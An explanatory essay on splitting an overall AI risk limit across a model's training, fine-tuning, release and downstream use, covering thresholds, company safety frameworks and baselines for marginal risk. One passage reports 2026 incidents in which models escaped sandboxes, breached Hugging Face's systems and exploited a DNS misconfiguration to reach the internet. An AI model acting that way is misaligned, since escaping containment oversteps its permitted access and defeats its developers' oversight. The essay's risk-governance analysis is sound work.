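# Dividing a total AI risk or capability limit across training, fine-tuning, release and downstream use

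## What is being divided, and why anyone would divide it

A risk budget is a total amount of acceptable risk that a developer or regulator treats as a quantity to be used up. Each stage of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's life uses up part of it. A developer trains the model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on selected material to shape its behaviour) and releases it, and then customers and other companies use it. Dividing the budget means giving each stage a share, in the hope that if the risk from each stage stays within its share, the model's total risk will stay within the budget.

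The reason to divide the limit is mostly organisational, since different people make the decisions at each stage, often months apart. A research team chooses what to train and for how long, and another team may decide which behaviours to train in or out. Executives approve the release. Outside firms then connect the model to tools and data that the developer may never see. The public bears the combined risk, but each of these groups looks at only one part of it.

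Suppose a regulator decides that one model may add at most 100 units of risk to the level without AI, where a unit is a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The limit is therefore one chance in 10,000 per year. Four groups, responsible for training, fine-tuning, release and downstream use, each compare their own decision with the limit of 100. Each finds that its decision adds 40 units and goes ahead. If the four amounts simply add, the model adds 160 units, although nobody broke a rule. If each group had been given a share of 25 units, the first group would have seen that its decision exceeded its share.

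### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Risk here means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, as defined in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.) A risk threshold is a limit on that combination. Older industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

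A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which further safeguards or a halt become necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one at systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. That description doesn't include a probability. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation at which legal or internal duties begin. For example, the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as posing systemic risk, and places stricter duties on their providers.

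The best use of each threshold depends on how early and how reliably it can be measured. Developers can forecast training compute before training begins, but compute is a poor proxy for risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities track risk better and are easier to evaluate than risk itself, which makes them a practical trigger for safeguards. Risk estimates address what people care about, but they are still highly unreliable. The three researchers therefore recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold, and basing day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability threshold. A company or regulator first sets the risk threshold. Analysts then map how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and identify the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that threshold and the safeguards that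 would bring it back under. That level becomes the capability threshold.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out outside factors, such as who is currently trying to mount an attack. A developer may therefore know which capability thresholds its model has crossed and still have no figure for the risk the model adds. A budget for harm needs such a figure, so a risk threshold is the natural candidate for division.

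### The stages of a model's life

A stage is a part of a model's life that begins or ends with a decision someone can make differently. The first stage is training in the narrow sense, in which the developer adjusts a very large set of numerical weights until the model predicts text and other data well. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights further, using chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning now often involves tools, so a model may run code before its training is finished.

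The developer's staff then use the model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research, in which the company trains, tests and uses models inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. During internal deployment, employees can let a model reach the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's research stage combines the invented example's training and fine-tuning stages, and its external deployment stage combines release and downstream use.

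Two events in 2026 showed that models can pose risks before release, and a budget that reserved the whole total for release would not have covered either. In July an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), described the breach as one of several incidents in which developers' models escaped safeguards and sandboxes during testing. On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited access to the internet; OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reported. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their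 capabilities, and disclosed that its monitoring had not previously covered all training runs and other model activity involving tools.

A developer can release a model as a hosted service, which it can monitor and withdraw, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. Downstream, other companies build the model into products and may fine-tune it again, which makes it harder to distinguish developers from users. Ziosi and colleagues find no standardised way to list who depends on whom, or who is responsible where one party's work meets another's, and they expect blind spots there. This is perhaps the best practical argument for giving each party a share of the limit, because each then has at least a written amount to answer for.

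### What companies do at present

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more have joined since. They undertook to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and to continue developing or deploying only if the residual risk, after safeguards, would stay below those thresholds. The assessments recur over the model's life, but the thresholds apply to the model or system as a whole, and the commitments do not divide the tolerable risk between training and release. They also do not require a risk figure, since companies may define their thresholds by capabilities, safeguards or deployment contexts instead.

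The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's members filled in this outline. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The procedure has two steps. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer deployed the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. Once a model crosses this threshold, the developer applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", a criterion for whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to deploy or to train further. That judgement draws on the capability tests, how well the safeguards are expected to work, and society's resilience to the harm.

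In effect, the scheme creates gates, or points where work stops unless stated conditions are met. Companies differ in where they place these gates. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both kinds of halting condition. Naver, Amazon and xAI had one only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had one only for development, and Cohere had neither. The comparison lists nine elements common to the policies, and dividing a total risk among stages is not one of them, although xAI and Magic do rely heavily on numerical benchmark results.

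The Forum's description dates from June 2025, and two of its leading members have since changed their approach. OpenAI's framework at the time called for safeguards before deployment and security controls during development for models at its "High" capability level. For models at its "Critical" level, it called for safeguards during development regardless of release plans. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. By November, OpenAI was asking at each of its three stages whether the combined protections were sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. That follows the lifecycle wording of the Seoul commitments more closely than a check before release would. However, OpenAI could still answer yes at all three stages without anyone adding up the risks accepted at each.

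Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its acceptance criterion. Its original 2023 policy paired capability levels with the mitigations required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2026 rewrite keeps the capability thresholds, so the Forum's first step still describes it. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans beside recommendations for the whole industry, which typically ask a developer for a "strong argument" that some catastrophic outcome will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own, because the overall risk depends on what many developers do and a lone pause could leave the least careful ones setting the pace. This fits awkwardly with the Seoul undertaking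 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds, although the signatories left themselves room to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly.

The same rewrite introduced the closest thing to a total in these frameworks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. For each threat, the company analyses the risk that remains after mitigation, then gives an overall assessment. Anthropic (2026) writes in its log of policy versions that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But Version 3.0 sets no numerical limit on overall risk, and it breaks the analysis down by threat and by model, so a reader could not work out from it how much risk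 a training team may use before the release team has to decide.

The EU AI Act is a partial precedent. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires developers to bring both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to a level judged acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues note. The Act separates risk by hazard rather than by stage, and it requires a separate judgement of the overall risk, so showing that the risk from each hazard is acceptable is not enough.

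There are reasonable arguments for using separate gates instead of a budget. If nobody can estimate a model's total risk reliably, dividing the estimate among four stages will not improve it. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give people an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and a team with a share of the budget would presumably have the same incentive. Unlike separate gates, though, a budget links the teams' decisions, so any risk one team accepts leaves less for the others.

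### Two questions to keep apart

Whether a division can provide that link depends on two properties that are easy to confuse, additivity and separability. The stages' contributions are additive if they sum to the total risk. A stage is separable if someone can assess its contribution, and so limit it, without knowing what happens at the other stages.

A delivery with two drivers passes the test of addition but fails the test of separability. Suppose a parcel leaves at 3:00 and must arrive within two hours, so the dispatcher allows each driver 60 minutes. If the first driver takes 45 minutes, the second sets out at 3:45 and needs 50, for a total of 95. If the first takes the full 60, the second sets out at 4:00, meets the afternoon traffic and needs 75, for a total of 135. In both cases the two driving times add up to the whole journey, so the parcel would arrive on time if both drivers kept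 to 60 minutes. But nobody can promise that the second driver will take 60 minutes or less without knowing how long the first took, and in the second case the first driver made the second run over while keeping to the allowance.

The stages of AI development and use plausibly behave the same way. A release team can control who gets access to a model and under what conditions, but the risk under those conditions depends on what the model can do, which the training team largely settled, and on whether its refusals survive further fine-tuning by customers. The stages' contributions may also not sum to the total risk, for instance when a disaster requires both a dangerous ability and a failed safeguard, so whether they do needs a formal test. The release team has the advantage of acting later, because it can examine the model it receives. The training team has to commit before anyone has decided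 who will get the model or what they will connect it to.

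## Fixing the total: which harm, over what period, and how much

Someone has to set the total limit before anyone can tell a training team how much of it the team may use. A limit of "at most 100 units" means little until the regulator has said which deaths count, over what period and across how many models. Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits from aviation, nuclear power, shipping, space launch and the transport of hazardous materials. They found no good general guidance on how to define a limit, so they proposed their own framework, which starts with the type of risk the limit covers and then turns to the acceptable level.

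### Which harms count

A type of risk is a group of scenarios, which a regulator can define by the harm alone, such as all deaths, or by harm and cause together, such as deaths from biological attacks. Limits that cover fewer scenarios should be stricter, because each applies to a smaller part of the overall risk. For rocket launches, the US regulator used to set three limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 it replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined, roughly the sum of the old limits. An operator whose rocket posed little toxic risk could then accept somewhat more risk from debris.

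The invented example covers only events that kill at least 1,000 people. An attack that killed 600 would use none of the example's 100 units, and neither would a cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set much lower thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model's estimated risk would be higher under that definition because it covers every event the example counts and many smaller ones.

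Anterola and colleagues avoid a cut-off by measuring expected harm per year. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attempt causes. They subtract the harm the same route would cause without AI, and add up the results for all routes. This puts small and large harms on one scale, but it treats some very different risks as equal. A one-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-ten chance of a single death both come to 0.1 expected deaths.

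Dutch nuclear regulators reject that equivalence. Their limit for an accident that kills 10 people is one in 100,000 per year, and it falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is one in a billion per year. The example uses a fixed threshold of 1,000 deaths, partly because regulators have published limits for that number.

The regulator also needs a rule for deciding which harms the model caused. At a minimum, the harm must not have happened without the model. That test alone is too broad, because a general-purpose model contributes a little to a vast number of events. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might count only first-order effects, which would include harm to users and harm by malicious users, but not harm to workers whose jobs AI replaces. The rule also affects how the limit is later divided, because downstream use would need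 no share if harm done through other companies' products were excluded.

The territory over which harm is counted is simpler to set. The US nuclear regulator assesses the risk to individuals among people within one mile of a plant, and the risk to society among the population within 50 miles. AI companies serve customers all over the world, and a cyberattack can reach any system on the internet, so Koessler and colleagues think the territory may need to be unrestricted. The example counts deaths anywhere.

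### Why every stage needs the same period

Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. An hourly limit is easy to convert into a yearly one if the activity is steady. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours equals one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Limits for the stages of an AI model's life are harder to convert because the stages differ so much in length. A training run takes months, while published weights remain available for years.

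Suppose, in the invented example, that a three-month training run carries a 20-in-a-million chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and that the published weights carry the same chance in each of the five years after release. Training is then four times as dangerous as release per month and equally dangerous per year, but release is five times as dangerous over the model's whole life, with 100 chances in a million against 20. Two teams could each correctly report "20" without naming a period, but the sum of their figures would be meaningless.

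Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would fit the yearly business cycle, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so harm from this year's release might fall outside this year's count. The example therefore applies the limit of 100 units to every year in which anyone can still use the model or a copy of it, and counts each event in the year it happens. If a thief copied the weights during training, the risk from the theft would keep counting against the limit long after the run had ended. A model that stayed at its limit for five years would accumulate a chance of about 500 in a million, or 0.05%, so a regulator who cares about the lifetime total must also limit the number of years.

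### One model, one developer or the whole industry

The example's limit of 100 units applies to one model. If the models' risks add, ten such models in service would be allowed 1,000 units in total, or 0.1% a year. That is an average of one event in 1,000 years instead of one in 10,000, even if every developer stays within the limit. With 50 models, the total allowance reaches 0.5% a year.

A limit for each model can also lead to disputes about what counts as a model. If every update counts as a new one, a developer gains another 100 units with each release while the old versions stay in use. Limiting each developer to 100 units would prevent this. A developer with five models in service would have to keep them to an average of 20 units each or retire some of them. But the total could still grow with the number of developers.

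A limit for the whole industry comes closest to what the public cares about, because people are harmed by the total risk, however small each developer's contribution. It is also the hardest to enforce, because no developer can ensure on its own that the industry stays within it. Anthropic has made this point about its own policy, and according to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its protections work for society only if other organisations provide similar ones. Someone with authority over all the developers would have to set each one's allowance and reduce it when a new company arrived. If an industry limit of 100 units were split equally among ten models, each would get 10, and adding an eleventh would reduce each share to about 9.

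Published proposals don't always make clear whether a limit covers one model, one developer or all AI systems. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance, their term for the total, as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, but they ask each developer to set its own until regulators step in. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that "an LLM" (a large language model) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If that limit covers all models together, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is capped at 10%. If ten models could each use the full 10% independently, the chance would be about 65%.

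Experts' current risk estimates are far higher than the example would allow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if things continue as they are. That is at least 2% a year for each of the 18, about twenty times the combined limit for ten models in the example. The comparison is loose, since the survey counts losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophes, as well as more than a million deaths, and its risks include inequality and environmental harm. Still, if the experts are even roughly right, a limit of this size would require a large change in practice.

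### Choosing the level

Koessler and colleagues find three main ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. One uses people's revealed preferences, the risks they accept in ordinary life. British regulators, for example, have considered the risks of common activities such as driving. But a driver chooses the risk and gets the benefit, which is not true of most people an AI-assisted attack might kill.

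The second way is to borrow from other industries. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor at the time, and most regulators seem to have copied limits in use elsewhere. This has produced some agreement on the acceptable risk of a single person's death, which many regulators set at one in a million per year. There is no such agreement on accidents that kill 1,000 people. A Sandia National Laboratories survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable levels ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000. The table converts some of these limits, along with the Dutch limit, into the example's units.

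| Limit for an event that kills 1,000 people | Chance per year | In the example's units |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| Netherlands, nuclear: limit | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |
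| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: acceptable | 1 in 100 billion | 0.00001 |
| Invented example: total for one AI model | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The example's total therefore equals the level at which the British regulator begins to call a risk unacceptable, and is 100,000 times the corresponding Swiss level. Scope may explain part of the gap, if a Swiss limit applies to one installation and the British one to many shipments. Even so, choosing which country's limit to copy can change the total far more than deciding later whether training gets 20 units or 30.

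A number borrowed from another field can also mislead if it refers to a different event. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the US nuclear regulator's requirement that large core meltdowns occur less than once in 10,000 years. The example's 100 units represent the same frequency, but for 1,000 deaths, whereas a meltdown need not kill anyone if the containment building holds. The example's limit is therefore much laxer than the nuclear rule.

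The third way is cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators other than those in shipping have carried out systematically. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death it causes, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the benefit, such as the value of basic scientific discoveries.

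Koessler and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis may still be necessary, because AI may offer benefits that no other industry can match. Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical, because the method works poorly for high uncertainty, public goods and harms that can't be quantified. Both points seem partly right. Cost-benefit analysis probably can't produce the number, but it does make the people who choose the number say what they are trading away.

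They have to settle three trade-offs in particular. Larger benefits are a reason to set a higher limit, and so are high costs of reducing the risk. Many industries account for those costs by setting two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. With the British figures, a model at 60 units would be permitted only if its developer had already taken every reasonable measure. The third trade-off is between missed dangers and false alarms. A regulator who fears missed dangers more should set the limit lower, especially for irreversible harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to build in a safety margin for this reason, though Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it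 out.

These judgements are political as much as technical, which is why Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and calls for public deliberation like the expert process behind aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Until regulators decide, Campos and colleagues propose that developers consult the public, publish their own risk tolerance and justify any departure from other industries' norms.

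Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds, even well-chosen ones, should inform decisions but not determine them while risk estimates remain unreliable. When an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to run further tests, or notify its board or the regulator, who could then veto the release. It might also keep a capability threshold unchanged despite a high risk estimate if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This flexibility makes a budget a weaker guarantee. If a team may exceed its share after a review, staying within the total depends on the reviewers, who would need to know how much the other teams have already used.

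### What companies have stated so far

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI looked for such totals in company policies. They scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

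Companies scored worse on setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all of the other nine scored below 10%. Most companies described, at least loosely, the harm they wanted to avoid. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse of its models, xAI set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. But no company stated a probability to go with the severity, so readers of OpenAI's framework can't tell whether the company would accept a one in 100 chance of such harm or only one in a million. No company documented a process for choosing its tolerance either.

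The scores warrant some caution because they measure what the documents promise, not what companies do. A company with good internal practices but a short document would score poorly. SaferAI also based its criteria on its own framework, by Campos and colleagues, and helped write the policy of G42, which came third. The finding about probabilities does not depend on the scoring, since anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

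Later changes have not filled the gap. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which came too late for the assessment, still has no numerical total. Anterola and colleagues, who compared thresholds in July 2026, found that it also dropped cyberattacks as a category, which the previous version had listed without setting a threshold. Of the three companies they compared, Google DeepMind came closest to a limit on harm. Its cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure for either the harm or the scale. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still describes the companies' frameworks as attempts to define capability thresholds.

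### Is a number worth having?

Some of the companies' reluctance is reasonable. One objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so nobody can foresee all its uses, and it seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem in tort and criminal law, where causing a harm is not enough for liability. A regulator can likewise specify which effects count. They think limits on developers are most clearly justified where a single event could do great harm and no downstream company could be held responsible instead. The example's threshold of 1,000 deaths fits the first condition but fits the second less well, because its total also covers harm that arises through downstream companies. It therefore relies on a broader rule of responsibility than the one they find easiest to defend.

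A limit set in advance prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep the estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own, and that companies bring in more assessors, including outsiders. Another remedy is to break a scenario into steps and give each to a different assessor, so that none of them could easily steer the final figure. For a biological attack, different assessors might estimate how much the model helps with the idea, getting the material, production, formulation and release. Somebody still has to choose the scenarios and combine the answers, and that person should probably not work for the developer.

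The most serious objection is that the data are too sparse. There have been few incidents, and the worst events have never happened. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Even the harm from ordinary cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological risks, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a precise figure can hide this kind of uncertainty and give decision-makers false confidence.

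One reply is that a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has stated a number. The other is that estimates can improve. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) credits risk modelling with part of the safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For AI, it recommends better-calibrated expert judgement, better methods for rare extreme events, and tested links between laboratory results and real-world harm. Koessler and colleagues would add records of near misses and small-scale harm.

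The first reply is a good argument for publishing a total, and the second is a good argument for investing in ways to check it. But today's estimates are still not accurate enough to distinguish 90 units from 110. For now, a regulator could use a total of 100 units to reject a model whose estimated risk is 10,000, but not to decide a close case. In biology, given the evidence Anterola and colleagues found, even that rejection would be hard to defend.

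## Choosing a baseline and counting increments

The limit in the invented example is 100 units above the level without AI. To apply it, a regulator needs to estimate the risk with the model and the risk without it, which is the baseline. The difference between the two is the increment, which most writers on AI policy call marginal risk, and only the increment counts against the budget.

Criminals used cyberattacks to steal data and extort companies long before language models existed. If a regulator counted all of that harm against each new model, every model would break the limit, even one that helped no attacker. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that where AI worsens an existing risk, the limit should usually apply to the increase. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.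 In the example, a model that adds 100 units of risk uses up the budget whether the risk was 10 units before or 10,000.

Loss of control is different because AI creates the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it in terms of an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A world without AI has no model to lose control of, so the baseline is zero and the increment is the whole risk. Analysts have to estimate that risk without a record of past disasters. The models that escaped their sandboxes in 2026 provide some evidence about the early steps of such a disaster but very little about the later ones. If the baseline is instead a world where other companies' models could already escape control, analysts also have to estimate how much one more model adds.

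### Estimating an increment

Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) developed a way to estimate increments and tried it on cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first build scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a means of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of plausible ones, most of which have historical precedents. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the team estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt gets through every necessary step, and the damage a successful attack does.

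The team first estimates these quantities for a world in which attackers use little or no AI, relying on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who disputed all three false ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with unusually good records.

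The team next estimates the change that language models make. Nobody can observe this change directly, so the team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence. Researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts what each quantity would be if a given task were the hardest a model could reliably do. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values.

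This can take the experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario, so the team also tried using a language model to simulate five invented experts. The simulated experts gave much lower estimates than the human experts of how useful models that had mastered one security benchmark would be to attackers.

A computer simulation combines the estimates by repeatedly drawing values from the experts' ranges. When an attack needs several steps in a row, the simulation multiplies their probabilities. When either of two independent routes would be enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works, so routes with chances of 10% and 20% give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The analysts then compare the resulting yearly risk with the baseline.

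The table applies the same arithmetic to invented numbers, for an attack that would kill at least 1,000 people if it succeeded. It uses single values instead of ranges.

| Invented quantity | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 5 | 6 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of completing the first step | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of completing the second step | 2% | 4% |
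| Chance of completing the third step | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Successful attacks per year | 40 in a million | 120 in a million |

The risk triples, and the increment is 80 units.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, two of which matter for this example. Their calculation doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. It also probably underestimates the total where rare, enormous events account for much of the harm. The limit in this example covers such events, those that kill at least 1,000 people, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately.

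The 80 units are also hard to attribute to any one developer. The companion paper compares a world with no significant use of AI with one in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The difference is due to language models of a certain ability, regardless of who made them. Suppose three developers sell equally capable models and an attacker needs only one. Each model adds 80 units compared with a world without AI, but nothing compared with a world that already contains the other two. Adding the three 80-unit figures gives 240, although the world's risk rose by only 80.

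### Four baselines and the case for each

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) distinguishes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, describes two further comparisons, one with the developer's previous model and one with competitors' models.

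The best argument for using a world without modern AI as the baseline is that it stays fixed when companies release new models, so the increment includes everything AI has added so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a version of this baseline in one threshold, which concerns models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The baseline there is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

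Such a world becomes harder to reconstruct each year. An experiment that compares people with and without AI help needs participants whose skills don't already depend on it, and they will become scarce. The regulator must also decide whether to freeze everything in 2023 or only AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI, a baseline frozen in 2023 attributes the extra risk to AI developers. The example's "level without AI" avoids this because it means the level of risk in today's world with AI removed.

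The advantage of comparing a model with those already available is that it measures what the decision at hand would change. If attackers can download a free model that gives them the same help, withholding a second one protects hardly anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models with published weights and concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities. The framework also notes that most evaluations don't make the comparison systematically, and that a comparison made on release day cannot determine how much harm the model will do downstream. It calls for new tests after any material change in training, tools or how the model is released.

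The reasons for using the developer's previous model as the baseline are mainly practical. The developer has full access to its new and previous models and can run the same tests on both, which it can rarely do with a rival's model. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue similarly for comparing any new AI system with the process it replaces, because the data needed to measure the absolute risk of either are often missing, expensive or years away. European transport regulation has a comparative rule of this kind, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art (Ziosi and colleagues).

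A baseline of what is already available includes competitors' models, but counting them raises a separate strategic problem. The case for counting them, which resembles Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, is that a developer that adopts strict safeguards when its competitors do not may fall behind them without making the public much safer. Whether that is true depends on how attackers and competitors respond.

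### Ten releases, each within the limit

In a second invented case, a regulator allows an increment of at most 20 units, and a developer makes ten successive releases that each add 10. Whether all ten releases stay within the limit depends entirely on the baseline.

| Invented release | Added since the previous release | Check against a limit of 20 | Total above the level without AI | Check against a limit of 20 |
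|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | passes | 10 | passes |
| Second | 10 | passes | 20 | passes |
| Third | 10 | passes | 30 | fails |
| Tenth | 10 | passes | 100 | fails |

With the previous release as the baseline, the developer passes ten checks in a row and adds 100 units in total, as much as the whole budget in the main example. With a fixed baseline, the developer has to stop at the third release. The moving baseline also gives the developer a reason to split releases. An upgrade that adds 30 units would fail as one release but pass as three updates of 10, even though the final risk is the same.

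The moving baseline is a valid way to measure added risk. If R₀ is the risk without AI and R₁ to R₁₀ are the risks after each release, then (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀. The intermediate terms cancel, so the ten increments sum to the same 100 units that the fixed baseline shows. The problem is that the regulator checks each increment without adding it to the earlier ones. A developer that kept a running sum could compare each release with the previous one, which is easier, and still respect a limit on the total.

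The increments add up correctly only if each comparison starts from the risk at which the last one ended. If customers connect an old model to new tools between releases, or the developer relaxes its safeguards, the risk rises between two comparisons and neither includes the rise. Errors also accumulate. If every comparison understates the increment by 5 units, the running sum is 50 units too low after ten releases. An occasional estimate against the fixed baseline, even a rough one, would help catch both problems.

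A limit that allows a percentage increase is worse than one that allows a fixed increase, because percentage increases compound. If each release may be 20% riskier than the last, the risk can double every four releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the overall risk. It particularly objects to using a developer's previous open release as the baseline for a new open-weight model. GAMAB avoids this growth because it permits no increase at all.

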